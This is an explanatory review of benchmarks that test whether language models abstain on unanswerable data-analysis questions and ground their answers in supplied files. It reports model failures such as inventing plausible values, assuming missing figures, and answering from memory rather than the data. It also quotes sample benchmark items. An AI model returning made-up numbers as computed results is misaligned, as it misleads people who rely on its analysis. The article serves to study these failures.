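# Benchmarks with known answers for abstention and evidence-grounded data analysis by language models

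## What these benchmarks test and why the answers must be known

A benchmark for scientific data analysis gives a language model a question and a set of data files, then scores the model's answer. Some benchmark designers control every value in the files, so they know before testing any model which questions can be answered from the files and what the answers are.

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) gives an example from a fermentation experiment that its program simulated. The task is to find the median of residual_glucose, the sugar left over at the end. It uses only rows with a temperature of 35 degrees and a biomass between 0.17 and 0.465, from files for run number 4, dated 28 May 2025, with a pH of 4, 5 or 6. The run number, date and pH are in the folder and file names, while temperature and biomass are columns inside the files. A model has to work that out, open the right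 files, filter the rows and take the median. If no rows remain after correct filtering, the model should say there is no median. A model that drops a filter without saying so, or makes up a plausible glucose level, returns a number that looks like a real result.

A model that does this work is an agent, meaning that it works in a loop, calling tools and reading their output before it gives a final answer. Each request to list a folder, read a file or run code is one tool call. The ground truth is the correct response to the task. The makers know it by computation, since they can run the same filters over the same files and count zero rows. The fermentation question is therefore unanswerable, meaning that the supplied data do not determine its answer. The correct response is abstention, an explicit statement that the available material does not allow an answer (or, in other settings, that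 the task should not go ahead). New data could still answer the question, since somebody could run the fermentation again and measure the glucose.

Now suppose some rows do remain and the model returns the right median. If the experiment is invented, that number almost has to come from the files. But if the question is which gene marks a well-studied cell type, the model may have seen the answer in training, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the data. An answer is evidence-grounded if it depends on the supplied data and changes when the data stop supporting it.

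### Three abilities in one number

A score on such a benchmark therefore combines three abilities: finding the relevant data and computing from them, recognising when the data hold no answer, and relying on the data rather than on prior knowledge from training. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 30 of them unanswerable, one model might answer all 70 answerable questions correctly but invent answers to the other 30. Another might answer only 40 of the 70 correctly but abstain on all 30. Both would score 70%, so a laboratory couldn't tell from the total whether its model invents answers or makes mistakes on answerable questions.

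A failure in one ability can also affect a model's score on another. A model that opens the wrong folder finds no matching rows and may abstain on a question that has an answer, but the same mistake may earn it full marks on an unanswerable question. Bentham and Srikumar point out that weaker models often go wrong while still looking for the files, before they reach the decision to abstain, so a low count of abstention errors doesn't prove good judgement.

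Models can score well on data-analysis questions without seeing the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested three Claude models on 18 biology questions from BAISBench, a benchmark that draws on single-cell studies, which measure gene activity cell by cell. The models averaged 95% with the data files and 83% with only the question and some background. Zhang and Li also edited the files so that the evidence for the answer disappeared or pointed to a different option. The models were right on the original files and also responsive to both edits in only 41% of cases. The question set is small, and its multiple-choice format lets a model find the correct answer by ruling out the other options as well as by remembering it. The 95% score counts answers reached in either way, although neither involves analyzing the evidence for the answer.

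### What published studies leave out

Bentham and Srikumar raise four objections to relying on benchmarks that come from published research. One is that journals favour positive, tidy findings, a bias that researchers were already documenting in the early 1990s. Someone who writes questions from papers therefore starts with cases where the data yielded an answer. Studies that never recorded a key variable, or whose teams defined it in incompatible ways, would naturally supply unanswerable questions, but they are less likely to be published. This argument rests on how people build such benchmarks, and counting the unanswerable questions in them would strengthen it. Still, it is hard to see where those questions would come from unless the benchmark makers added them on purpose.

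A model may also know published results already, as the 83% shows. Prior knowledge can raise its score, or lower it if the model discounts a surprising pattern in the data because it contradicts the familiar account. In both cases, the score is a poor measure of evidence grounding.

Human labels can also be wrong. Zhang and Li reviewed the 193 questions in the discovery part of BAISBench and found 22 that could be answered by computing a statistic from the supplied data. For four of these, the data did not support the official answer. On those four, a model that remembered the expected answer would score higher than a careful analyst.

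The remaining objection is practical. Large scientific collections cost money to store and distribute, and some are legally restricted. These problems affect who can run a benchmark more than what its score means, and of the four objections, this is the only one that a benchmark maker with a generous budget could accept.

Synthetic data avoid these problems but are less realistic. Bentham and Srikumar acknowledge this, describing the main advantage of their benchmark as "control rather than realism". Their files contain only the kinds of mess that the program can produce, and future models might learn its regularities. An empty filter is also a much clearer case than most that working scientists meet, because their evidence is more often thin or contradictory than absent. And a model has little to remember about an invented experiment, so the benchmark cannot show whether the model would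 set memory aside when memory and data conflict. Testing that would require building the conflict in deliberately, which Bentham and Srikumar leave for later work.

### Abstention on text alone

Most research on abstention has not used data files. SQuAD 2.0 (2018), a reading test on Wikipedia passages, combines 100,000 questions that the passage answers with over 50,000 that it does not. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave 10,000 of these questions to newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of the unanswerable ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.3%, against 51% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Another language model then graded the two frontier models' answers against the passage, without the human labels, and accepted over 90% of them. Sekharan and colleagues stress that one model's grades do not establish whether the answers or the labels are right. However, the labels are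 themselves the opinions of crowd workers, and there is no way to compute the correct ones.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is much broader in scope. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions too. The questions are of six kinds: those with no known answer, those that rest on a false premise, those whose answer has changed since the model's training, those that depend on personal opinion, those that leave unclear what the asker wants, and those that omit a fact needed for the solution. In a question of the last kind, a dog owner might give a dose per kilogram and ask how much to administer, without giving the dog's weight.

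Model size had little effect on abstention, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer did not reflect. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward used in training, which favours definite answers. The 24% figure comes from two models that newer ones have long since surpassed. It also depends on a small language model that classified responses as abstentions or not, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. That error rate could make models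 with similar scores hard to rank, but it is less of a concern for a drop of this size.

The finding has held up for small and mid-sized open-weight models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six model families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions abstained less reliably than they answered, even though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned versions generally abstained more reliably than they answered. The reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning text, but kept reasoning.

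*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes the same habit in the Qwen3 family. One problem gives the price of a long payphone call from a certain minute onwards but omits the initial rate. The model typically notes that the rate is missing, assumes one, and returns an exact dollar figure. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B solved about nine in ten answerable problems but abstained on only 47% and 48% of the unanswerable ones. Adding a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information suffices and otherwise abstain raised those abstention rates to 75% and 79%, and lowered accuracy on the answerable problems by at most about two percentage points. Much of the failure evidently comes from how the model interprets its task, and a benchmark score will depend heavily on whether the prompt mentions abstention.

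Results for commercial models are harder to summarize. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three on one AbstentionBench dataset per question type. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Why the question has no answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| Unclear what the asker wants | 100 | 84 | 96 |
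| Matter of opinion | 86 | 93 | 100 |
| Needed fact missing | 62 | 68 | 62 |
| False premise | 56 | 59 | 67 |
| Answer has changed since training | 73 | 36 | 20 |

Models already did well in 2025 on questions that nobody can answer. The row with a missing fact matters most for data analysis, because its mathematics problems lack one number needed to solve them, much like the fermentation question. All three models still answered roughly one in three of these problems. More thinking may not help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that in tests with robot instructions, models of the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

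*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later models abstain more often when the right answer is missing. It put 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research to eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place, and the models could always abstain. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Replacing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The change was statistically clear for just two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, at about 11 points each.

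Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first condition as false, which seems harsh. The models were not given the papers, and a model that lacks the answer cannot determine whether the list contains it, so abstaining may have been the honest choice. When a benchmark supplies no evidence, the right response depends on what each model learned in training, so the benchmark's makers cannot compute it.

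An agent faces a further difficulty because it may find the reason to stop only after several tool calls. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, which makes one of them a task the agent should decline, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Deciding at random whether to act earns at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. Skill at completing tasks was largely independent of skill at declining them. The benchmark scores only the decision to act, so an agent could do well on it and still make mistakes in the analysis, such as taking the median of the wrong column.

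### Three ways to obtain known answers

To test computation, abstention and evidence grounding together, benchmark makers need files whose contents they know. They can get these files in three ways. The first is to generate everything with a program that creates a fictional project, lays out the folders and draws every value from recorded distributions, as in the fermentation example. This method can produce any number of questions, but they are only as realistic as the program makes them.

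Benchmark designers can also design a synthetic problem by hand. A specialist decides what effect the data should contain and what a sound analysis should recover, then produces data to match. GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of multi-stage genetics problems from which Zhang and Li took four, uses this method. Each problem can go deeper than a generated one, but it takes an expert's time to make.

The third way is to edit real data. Zhang and Li took the BAISBench files and either deleted the relevant gene or moved its activity to a different cell type, depending on the question. The edited files keep the noise and oddities of real measurements. The model can also still draw on whatever it remembers about the subject, which a test of evidence grounding needs. The makers must first confirm that the unedited data support the official answer, then recompute the deciding statistic on every edited file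 to check that the answer has disappeared or changed as intended.

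## Generating a scientific data repository from a random seed

InfiniteScienceGym takes the first of these routes and generates everything. Its simulator starts from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice the program makes. The same seed should always produce the same repository, a folder tree of data files that imitates the files of one research project. Bentham and Srikumar therefore release code and seeds instead of data, and the simulator can produce any file in a repository on request.

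### Inventing the project

The simulator first picks a subject by drawing one of 22 fields, then a domain within that field, then a subdomain, from a taxonomy with more than 230 domains and 780 subdomains. The fields range from astronomy to sociology and differ a lot in size. Biomedical and health science has 68 subdomains, while statistics has 18. If every option in a draw is equally likely, all fields come up equally often, and an average statistics subdomain comes up nearly four times as often as an average biomedical one. Bentham and Srikumar wanted variety and do not present the taxonomy as an accurate representation of science, so an average score over many repositories does not weight fields by how much research they produce.

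Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight language model, then writes the specification of a fictional project in the chosen subdomain. The specification contains a title, an abstract, a template for folder and file names, and a list of variables with descriptions. The title and abstract go into a README file that the tested model can read. The rest, including the code that produces the measurements, stays hidden from the tested model. A separate question generator uses the specification to identify the folders and columns each question refers to.

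### Folder names that carry data

As in the fermentation example, part of each experiment's data is in the path, the folder and file names that lead to a file. In repository 369, the first folder in the path "intens_medium-ses_high-loc_suburban/rce_wh/mode_stem.csv" seems to record a medium intensity, a high socioeconomic status and a suburban location. Real laboratories often name files this way.

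The template has a placeholder for each such variable, and the simulator forms every possible combination of the placeholders' values. Six placeholders with 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 8 values would give 11,520 possible files. The simulator keeps only some of them, and the number n that it keeps comes from this formula:

n = 15 + B × (min(10,000, m) − 15)

Here m is the number of possible combinations, and B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with parameters 1.05 and 25. Most values of B are close to zero, and their mean is 1.05 / 26.05, or about 0.04. With 11,520 combinations the upper bound of 10,000 applies, and the average repository has 15 + 0.0403 × 9,985 files, which is about 417. The median is lower, a little over 300, and about seven repositories in ten have fewer than 500 files. A template with only 600 combinations gives about 39 files on average. (The formula assumes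 at least 15 combinations. With fewer, it can ask for more files than exist.)

The repositories are therefore sparse. A laboratory that planned an experiment with 600 combinations of conditions would normally try to run most of them or choose a subset systematically. A simulated repository contains only a few per cent of the combinations, selected at random. This is useful for testing abstention because missing combinations are common, so the agent can't infer from a missing file that someone removed it.

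Combining the placeholders freely also produces experiments that could not have happened. Repository 23 appears to describe machine learning on encrypted data. One of its files is in a folder named for the Paillier encryption scheme, but in a subfolder named for a different scheme, BFV. This is probably because the specification has separate, unlinked placeholders for the overall condition and the encryption. A question about this file still has an exact answer, but an agent that notices the contradiction has to decide which folder name to believe, and a careful one might waste several tool calls on it.

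### Filling one file

Each file contains a table with columns for independent and dependent variables. The simulator draws the independent variables from named probability distributions, such as the normal distribution. For each dependent variable, Qwen3 4B writes a Python function that computes its value from the conditions in the path, the independent columns and a random error.

To produce a file, the simulator goes through these steps:

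1. It sets the repository's seed and generates the specification.
2. It reads the experimental conditions off the requested path.
3. It converts the path into a number with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length number, and sets this number as the new seed.
4. It draws the number of rows from a normal distribution.
5. It draws a value in every row for each independent variable.
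6. It draws normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and computes each dependent variable with its function.
7. It writes the table in the format that the file extension calls for: .csv, .json, .jsonl, .log, .txt or .xlsx.

The second seed in step 3 is specific to each file's path, so the simulator can generate any file without generating the others first. An agent that opens the fortieth file first gets the same rows as one that opens it last. With a single seed for the whole repository, the fortieth file would depend on how many random numbers the first 39 had used, and the simulator would have to generate them all in order. SHA-256 gives completely different numbers for two paths that differ by one character, so neighbouring files don't share their random draws.

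In Bentham and Srikumar's pseudocode, the new seed depends only on the path. If two repositories contained the same path, they would start from the same random numbers there, although their columns would usually differ. A shared path is unlikely because the paths are long and full of abbreviations. A simulator with plainer file names, such as "data/run_1.csv", should hash the repository's seed together with the path.

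The steps also limit which relationships the data can contain. In the pseudocode, the simulator draws each independent column separately, so two of them can be correlated only by chance, whereas age, weight and blood pressure are correlated in real studies. The simulator also cannot use one dependent variable as an input to another. In a real fermentation, yeast makes ethanol from the glucose it consumes. If ethanol and glucose are both dependent variables in the simulation, they share the same conditions, but nothing ensures that the amount of ethanol produced is consistent with the amount of glucose consumed.

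### One value from repository 118

Repository 118 imitates a project on ethanol yield in yeast. One of its dependent variables is the glucose consumption rate, in grams per litre per hour, and Bentham and Srikumar print the function that Qwen3 4B wrote for it. The function multiplies a base value of 0.8 by seven factors, one for each condition that it uses. Take a knockout strain (yeast with a gene disabled) in its early growth phase, at hour 0, without oxygen, at pH 4.0 and 35°C, with 100 grams of glucose per litre:

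| Condition | Setting | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth phase | early | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 35°C | 1.713 |
| Glucose concentration | 100 g/L | 0.5 |
| Oxygen | none | 1.0 |
| pH | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Genotype | knockout | 0.7 |
| Time | hour 0 | 1.0 |

The product is about 0.65. The function then adds the random error and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 2 to 2.

The function looks up the factors for growth phase, oxygen and genotype in short lists and calculates the other four. Its formula for the temperature factor is:

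1 + 0.1 × (T − 25) × (1 − exp(−0.05 × (T − 30)²))

A code comment beside the formula describes a bell-shaped curve with a peak at 30°C, which is a reasonable optimum for yeast. But the formula subtracts its exponential term, a bell curve centred on 30, from 1, so the factor has a local minimum at 30°C. There the last bracket is zero and the factor is 1.0. At 35°C the bracket is 1 − exp(−1.25), or about 0.713, and the factor is 1.713. The same yeast would consume 0.38 grams per litre per hour at 30°C, compared with 0.65 at 35°C. Above 30°C the factor keeps rising until it reaches a cap of 2.0 just below 37°C.

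Three other comments in the function don't match the code either. The pH factor should peak at 4.5 but peaks at 6. Consumption should be highest in the middle growth phase, but the early phase has a factor of 1.5 and the middle phase 1.0. Extra glucose should have diminishing returns, but the code makes the factor proportional to glucose.

The upper limit of 2 causes a different oddity. An overexpression strain in its early phase, at hour 0, with air, 200 grams of glucose, pH 5 and 35°C, would have a rate of about 3.85 before noise. The function caps the rate at 2, so nearly every row with these conditions shows exactly 2.0 unless the noise is very large. In a real laboratory, a column like this would make people suspect that the instrument had reached the top of its range.

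### Exact answers from wrong biology

None of this affects the answer key. To answer a question about the mean consumption rate in rows at 35°C, the answer program selects those rows and takes their mean. The result is correct for the table even if real yeast behaves differently. An error in the function changes the numbers in the table itself, so the tested model and the answer program work from the same flawed data.

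No answer depends on the science being right, which is a strength of the benchmark. Checking the biology, physics and economics of 780 subdomains would take many specialists, so the benchmark avoids that work, and it can use a small, cheap model to do the writing. The shape of the temperature curve makes no difference to a test of whether an agent finds the right files, filters the rows and computes a statistic.

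An agent can lose marks for reasoning like a scientist about errors in the generated data. If it notices that half the rates are exactly 2.0, suspects a saturated instrument and declines to report a mean, the benchmark marks it wrong, though a supervisor might praise it. The same happens to an agent that sees yeast speeding up past 30°C and suspects swapped labels. Such errors also create accidental conflicts between the data and prior knowledge. These conflicts could help test evidence grounding, but nobody has recorded where they are, so the benchmark's makers cannot score those questions separately.

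### What the experts judged

Bentham and Srikumar asked 19 researchers, who all held a doctorate or were working towards one, whether the repositories looked plausible. The researchers came from six of the 22 fields: computer science, biomedical and health science, astronomy, mechanical and aerospace engineering, biology, and psychology. Each saw three generated repositories from their own area, with the title, abstract and all files. They rated the folder organisation, file names, level of messiness, column names and column values on a five-point scale, and said whether they could tell that the repository was simulated.

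For each of the six items, a one-sided sign test rejected, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the median rating was neutral or worse. A sign test only counts favourable and unfavourable ratings, so "somewhat agree" counts as much as "strongly agree". It is also easy to pass, since with one rating per expert and no neutral ones, 14 favourable ratings out of 19 would be enough. If the test treated all 57 ratings as separate, 36 would be enough, but this would overstate the evidence because three ratings from one person are not independent.

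The experts saw no real repositories for comparison, so the study cannot show how often they would have mistaken a real project for a simulated one. Browsing would also be unlikely to expose the temperature error in repository 118, because each rate looks reasonable and the error is visible only when the rates are plotted against temperature. The study is decent evidence that the folders, names and typical values look right in six fields, but it provides little evidence about the relationships between columns and none about the other 16 fields.

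### Regenerating the same repository

Bentham and Srikumar claim that the repositories, questions and answers are exactly reproducible, but that model scores are only partially reproducible because companies change their models. The first claim holds only if the software and hardware match. Qwen3 4B writes the specification one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and different graphics processors can round its calculations slightly differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model outputs, and the text may diverge from there. Different versions of a random-number library can also produce different draws from the same seed.

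If one abbreviation in the path template changes, every path containing it gets a new hash, and every value in those files changes. Each laboratory's answer key would still be correct for its own files, but two laboratories using the same seed could be testing their models on different questions without knowing it.

A benchmark maker can easily fix this problem by saving each specification, including the Python functions, and publishing it with the library versions and a checksum for every file. Other laboratories can then generate the files from the saved specification, without using the language model, and compare checksums. The tested model should not have access to the specifications, because they reveal how the data were generated.

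### Simulating a company's history

InfiniteScienceGym does not simulate the history that usually lies behind messy data. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform from Google that generates company databases by simulating the events that produced them. In its small example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on day 3 of a 14-day simulation. The change leaves a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new column with blanks for earlier sales, and a memo announcing it. On day 10, a new policy introduces free staff drinks, which appear as sales of $0. An agent has to find and apply such rules to answer questions about sales.

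Language models propose event types, and a person can review them. The platform compiles each type into a program built from 12 basic operations, such as creating a table or writing a document, and runs the programs on a virtual calendar. A hidden log records every operation. The platform uses the log, tables and documents to derive questions and reference programs that compute the answers. Zhang, Garg and colleagues generated seven databases with 256 questions this way. The largest database has about 1,000 operational tables.

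Larger models still make the kind of error found in repository 118. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon for six databases and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the largest. The generated programs violated 12.7% of the required dependencies between columns or rows, for instance by drawing two related columns independently. The reference answers remain valid, as in InfiniteScienceGym, because the platform computes them from the finished database. It also audits them against the log.

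The answers are harder to guarantee, though, because many depend on choosing the right table or applying a rule from a document. One question asked how many customers held bronze loyalty status on 21 August. The first reference program counted 880, using a table that a later event had overwritten. The log exposed the mistake, and the corrected answer was 826. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 880 in all 12 of its runs. Zhang and colleagues cite strong models' close agreement with the reference answers as confirmation that those answers are right, but this case shows that a model and an answer key can share an error.

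Zhang and colleagues also compared their data with real data, which is a firmer check than expert impressions. In the simulated bank, 28.3% of transactions fell on weekends, against 29.1% in a real Czech bank's records. Balances added up on 92.3% of account-days, against 100% in the real data. Zhang and colleagues consider realistic values secondary because the difficulty of their questions lies mostly in finding the right tables and rules, which is reasonable for their purpose. The platform has a more basic limit for testing abstention, because it keeps a question only if the reference program returns a non-empty result, so every question has an answer.

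### Asking for the rule itself

InfiniteScienceGym uses the function behind a column only to generate numbers. *SEDRAS*, a framework presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests whether a model can find the hidden rule behind the data. Its 600 synthetic scenarios vary in the logic of the rule, how the data appear (for example, as symbols, text or files) and how the model may explore them. The model writes a theory in plain language, then turns it into code in a separate conversation, and a program compares that code with the true rule.

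For repository 118, this approach would reward a model for discovering that consumption dips at 30°C and deduct marks for repeating the textbook optimum. Because the theory is translated into code in a separate conversation, the written version has to include the whole discovery, although a sound theory could still lose points if it is translated incorrectly.

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best overall score, while GPT 5.2 led on purely symbolic data and Claude Opus 4.5 on files. This ranking is dated, since newer models have replaced these. All the models tested did badly when they had to choose which data to examine, and explored less efficiently than a baseline that chose at random. InfiniteScienceGym tests this skill only in part, because its agents must decide which files to open but the question already states what to compute.

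## Writing questions that the data can and cannot answer

InfiniteScienceGym's question generator uses the hidden parts of the project specification, including the type of each column, so it can refer to any column by its exact name and compute the answer from the files.

One of its questions concerns a single file in repository 226. The generator drew two columns, err_rate_change and acc_std, and a statistic, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It also drew three filters, which keep only the rows where mean_latency is at least 1500, err_clust_freq is "scattered", and ret_acc is "low" or "med". A template turned these choices into one long sentence. To get the answer, the generator filters the file and calculates the correlation in the remaining rows.

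The same method works on real data. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2026) uses 20 question templates about World Bank statistics, with slots such as country, region, indicator and year. The program that computes the correct answers calls the same tools that the tested models receive, so a model can always reach the answer with those tools.

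### Eleven types of question

InfiniteScienceGym has eleven question types in five categories, which Bentham and Srikumar rank from easiest to hardest. The table gives a shortened version of one published example of each type and the number of such questions in their evaluation.

| Category | Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository metadata | README | Is there a README file? | 16 |
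| Repository metadata | Title | What is the project's title? | 13 |
| Repository metadata | Abstract | What is the project's abstract? | 16 |
| File metadata | Extension | Which extension do the data files have? | 14 |
| File metadata | Row count | How many data rows does this file have? | 82 |
| Directory traversal | Prefix | How many paths begin with "ltypeperiodic/tau2"? | 57 |
| Directory traversal | Condition | How many files have mut_type "mim", the date 1 May 2024 and sequence number 1, 3 or 5? | 53 |
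| One-variable statistics | Single file | In this file, what is the variance of comm_latency in rows that pass three filters? | 55 |
| One-variable statistics | Condition | Across all files that meet two conditions, what is the most common agg_weighting in rows that pass three filters? | 61 |
| Two-variable statistics | Statistic | In this file, what is the correlation between err_rate_change and acc_std in rows that pass three filters? | 64 |
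| Two-variable statistics | Hypothesis | In this file, does a chi-square test at the 0.01 level reject the hypothesis that misclass_rate and small_sz_flag are unrelated? | 69 |

Bentham and Srikumar sampled these 500 questions from 15,988 about the first 500 repositories. The data was enough to answer 361 of them but not the other 139. The first four types are rare because the generator writes one question of each per repository, but five of each type that involves a random file or filter. Each of the four has only 13 to 16 questions in the sample, too few to compare models on that type alone.

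The 139 unanswerable questions are probably concentrated in a few types. If no file meets the conditions in a directory question, the number of matching files is zero, which is a valid answer, but the median of no rows doesn't exist. If all 139 were among the 249 statistical questions, 56% of those would be unanswerable, and an agent could do well at abstention by declining statistical questions more readily than others. A builder should publish the number of unanswerable questions of each type so that readers can check for this.

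### What makes a question unanswerable

Bentham and Srikumar name four reasons why the data may not determine an answer: a missing variable, an unobserved confounder (an unmeasured factor that influences both variables being compared), too little statistical power, and an ambiguous definition. Their two worked examples show other problems. In one, the filters leave no files or rows. In the other, the question requires an operation that is invalid for the column's type, such as the median of a column that isn't continuous.

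It is not obvious how three of the four named reasons could arise in the eleven question types. A confounder can make it impossible to say whether one variable causes another, but the template questions are only about a correlation or a test result, which has the same value whatever caused the pattern. With too little data, a test often fails to detect a real relationship, but the question is whether the test rejects the null hypothesis, and the answer is then "no". Definitions are hardly ambiguous when the exact column is given in the template. The fourth reason, a missing variable, could easily arise if a template were filled in with a column that the file lacks, although none of the published examples is clearly of this kind.

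The abstention score therefore seems to measure mainly whether an agent notices an empty selection or a statistic that doesn't suit the column. An agent could catch every such case and still draw causal conclusions from confounded data.

A builder who wants to test for confounding needs new templates and matching data. Suppose a simulated laboratory ran its 35-degree fermentations only in May and its 30-degree fermentations only in June, and switched to a new yeast supplier at the start of June. The data then cannot answer whether the higher temperature raised the ethanol yield, because no calculation on these files can separate the effect of temperature from that of the supplier. The program can verify this by checking that no file combines the higher temperature with the new supplier or the lower temperature with the old supplier.

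### How far the guarantee holds

Bentham and Srikumar write that their unanswerable questions are "guaranteed by construction", whereas other benchmarks rely on experts or automated filters to identify such questions. They also call their notion of unanswerability operational and specific to the benchmark. The guarantee is sound when a question asks for the median of an empty selection, because no competent analyst could defend any number as the answer.

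It is weaker for operations that the benchmark labels invalid. A column of enzyme names has no median, but the simulator also creates columns of whole numbers, such as counts, and statisticians often report the median of counts. If the generator treats every column that isn't continuous as having no median, it will mark correct answers as wrong.

Small selections cause a similar problem. If the filters in a variance question leave exactly one row, the Python library NumPy by default divides by the number of rows and returns 0, while pandas divides by one less than that and returns "not a number". The tested agents have both libraries, so whether they answer or abstain could depend on which one they use. Even with ten rows, the two variances differ by 11%, and the published variance questions don't specify which to use. A question about the most common value also has two answers if two values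 tie for most common.

The chi-square example in the table is harder to settle. A chi-square test compares the counts in a table with those expected if the two variables were unrelated, so it needs categories. The column small_sz_flag has two categories, but misclass_rate is, judging by its name, a continuous quantity. *Use of web-based species occurrence information systems by academics and government professionals* supports the answer "not possible", because it lists unsuitability for continuous data among the test's limitations. However, researchers often group a continuous quantity into bands before running the test. *Multi-level barriers to fruit and vegetable waste awareness and management among retailers*, for example, reports chi-square tests on age groups.

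The choice of bands can decide the result. In a hypothetical file of 80 rows, 40 have the flag and 40 don't. If an analyst splits the rates at 0.1, 28 flagged and 14 unflagged rows fall above the line. The chi-square statistic is then 9.8, which exceeds the threshold of 6.6 for a 2-by-2 table at the 0.01 level, so the answer is "yes". If the analyst splits the rates at 0.2 instead, 14 flagged and 6 unflagged rows fall above the line, the statistic is 4.3, and the answer is "no".

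Skipping the bands doesn't help. If a program treats each distinct rate as its own category and all n rates differ, the statistic always equals n, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 80 rows this gives a p-value of about 0.45, so the program would answer "no" even if the flag depended entirely on the rate. The table also breaks the usual rule on sample size, because the expected count in each cell is 0.5. *Urban green space engagement patterns and mental health in a Mediterranean City* gives the rule as no expected count below one and at most a fifth of them below five, and reports merging answer categories when a table didn't meet it.

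The data give no single answer until somebody chooses the bands, so "not possible" is correct on a strict reading. But an analyst who states the bands and reports the result has also done sound work. A benchmark that marks this as a failure to abstain measures whether the analyst follows a convention. The builder could put the bands in the question or leave such questions out.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish questions about their World Bank data for which all the figures exist, those for which critical figures are missing, and those for which only some are available. They leave out the third kind. If a few countries in a region have no figure, for instance, one can still average the others, but whether one should is debatable. Excluding these questions keeps the answer key unambiguous, but it means the benchmark doesn't test a decision that analysts of real data make constantly.

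Builders who start from real data have to make such exclusions by hand. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) started with 1,840 candidate questions and kept 211. Reasons for discarding a question included several plausible answers and documentation too thin to establish what the columns meant. Some of the poorly documented cases might have made realistic abstention questions. But deciding how much documentation is enough takes judgment, so a builder who included them could no longer guarantee a known answer.

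### When rewording changes the question

Scientists don't phrase questions the way the templates do, so InfiniteScienceGym also has a language model rewrite each question in more natural language. The model sees the full project specification, including a description of every variable, so it can turn "t_to_ad" into "time to amplitude death", the time until a set of oscillators stops oscillating. If the question names a file, the program replaces the path with a placeholder and restores it afterwards, so the model can't miscopy it. The filters have no such protection, so the model could change one while the answer key stays the same.

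A question about repository 232 asks for the variance of phase coherence in rows where the time to amplitude death is at most 269.3. Qwen3 4B paraphrased this condition as cases in which the oscillations "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds". That describes the rows above the limit, but the answer key still contains the variance for the rows at or below it. An agent that reads the paraphrase correctly will use the rows above the limit and be marked wrong. If there are no such rows, it will abstain, and the benchmark will count this as a false abstention.

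Other changes are easier to miss. In the chi-square example, Gemma 3 27B dropped the name of the test, leaving only the question of whether the relationship was statistically significant. An agent could then reasonably choose a test suited to a continuous rate, such as a rank-based test, and get a different result. In the fermentation question from the opening section, the template allows pH values of 4, 5 or 6, but Gemma's version specifies acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", so any files in the repository at pH 4.5 would also belong in the calculation.

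Bentham and Srikumar manually checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models. Nearly all were fluent, but many no longer meant the same as the template. The last row of the table gives the percentage that kept the meaning. The other rows give each tested model's accuracy, in per cent, on the templates and on the paraphrases.

| Tested model | Templates | Paraphrases by GPT-OSS 20B | Paraphrases by Qwen3 4B | Paraphrases by Gemma 3 27B |
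|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| *Paraphrases with the same meaning* | | *96* | *78* | *62* |

The audit covered only 50 paraphrases per model, so Gemma's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Gemma may not be worse than Qwen at this task, but it is clearly worse than GPT-OSS.

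Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7% on the templates and 27.8% on Gemma's paraphrases. It lost less than two points on GPT-OSS's paraphrases, which are just as natural and almost always keep the meaning, so the drop on Gemma's doesn't show that Claude copes badly with ordinary scientific language.

A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in accuracy could come from wrong answer keys. If Claude answered every question whose meaning had changed incorrectly and did as well as before on the rest, its accuracy on Gemma's paraphrases would be 43.7% × 0.62, or 27.1%, which is very close to its measured accuracy. On GPT-OSS's paraphrases, the same calculation gives 42.0%, and the measured accuracy was 41.9%.

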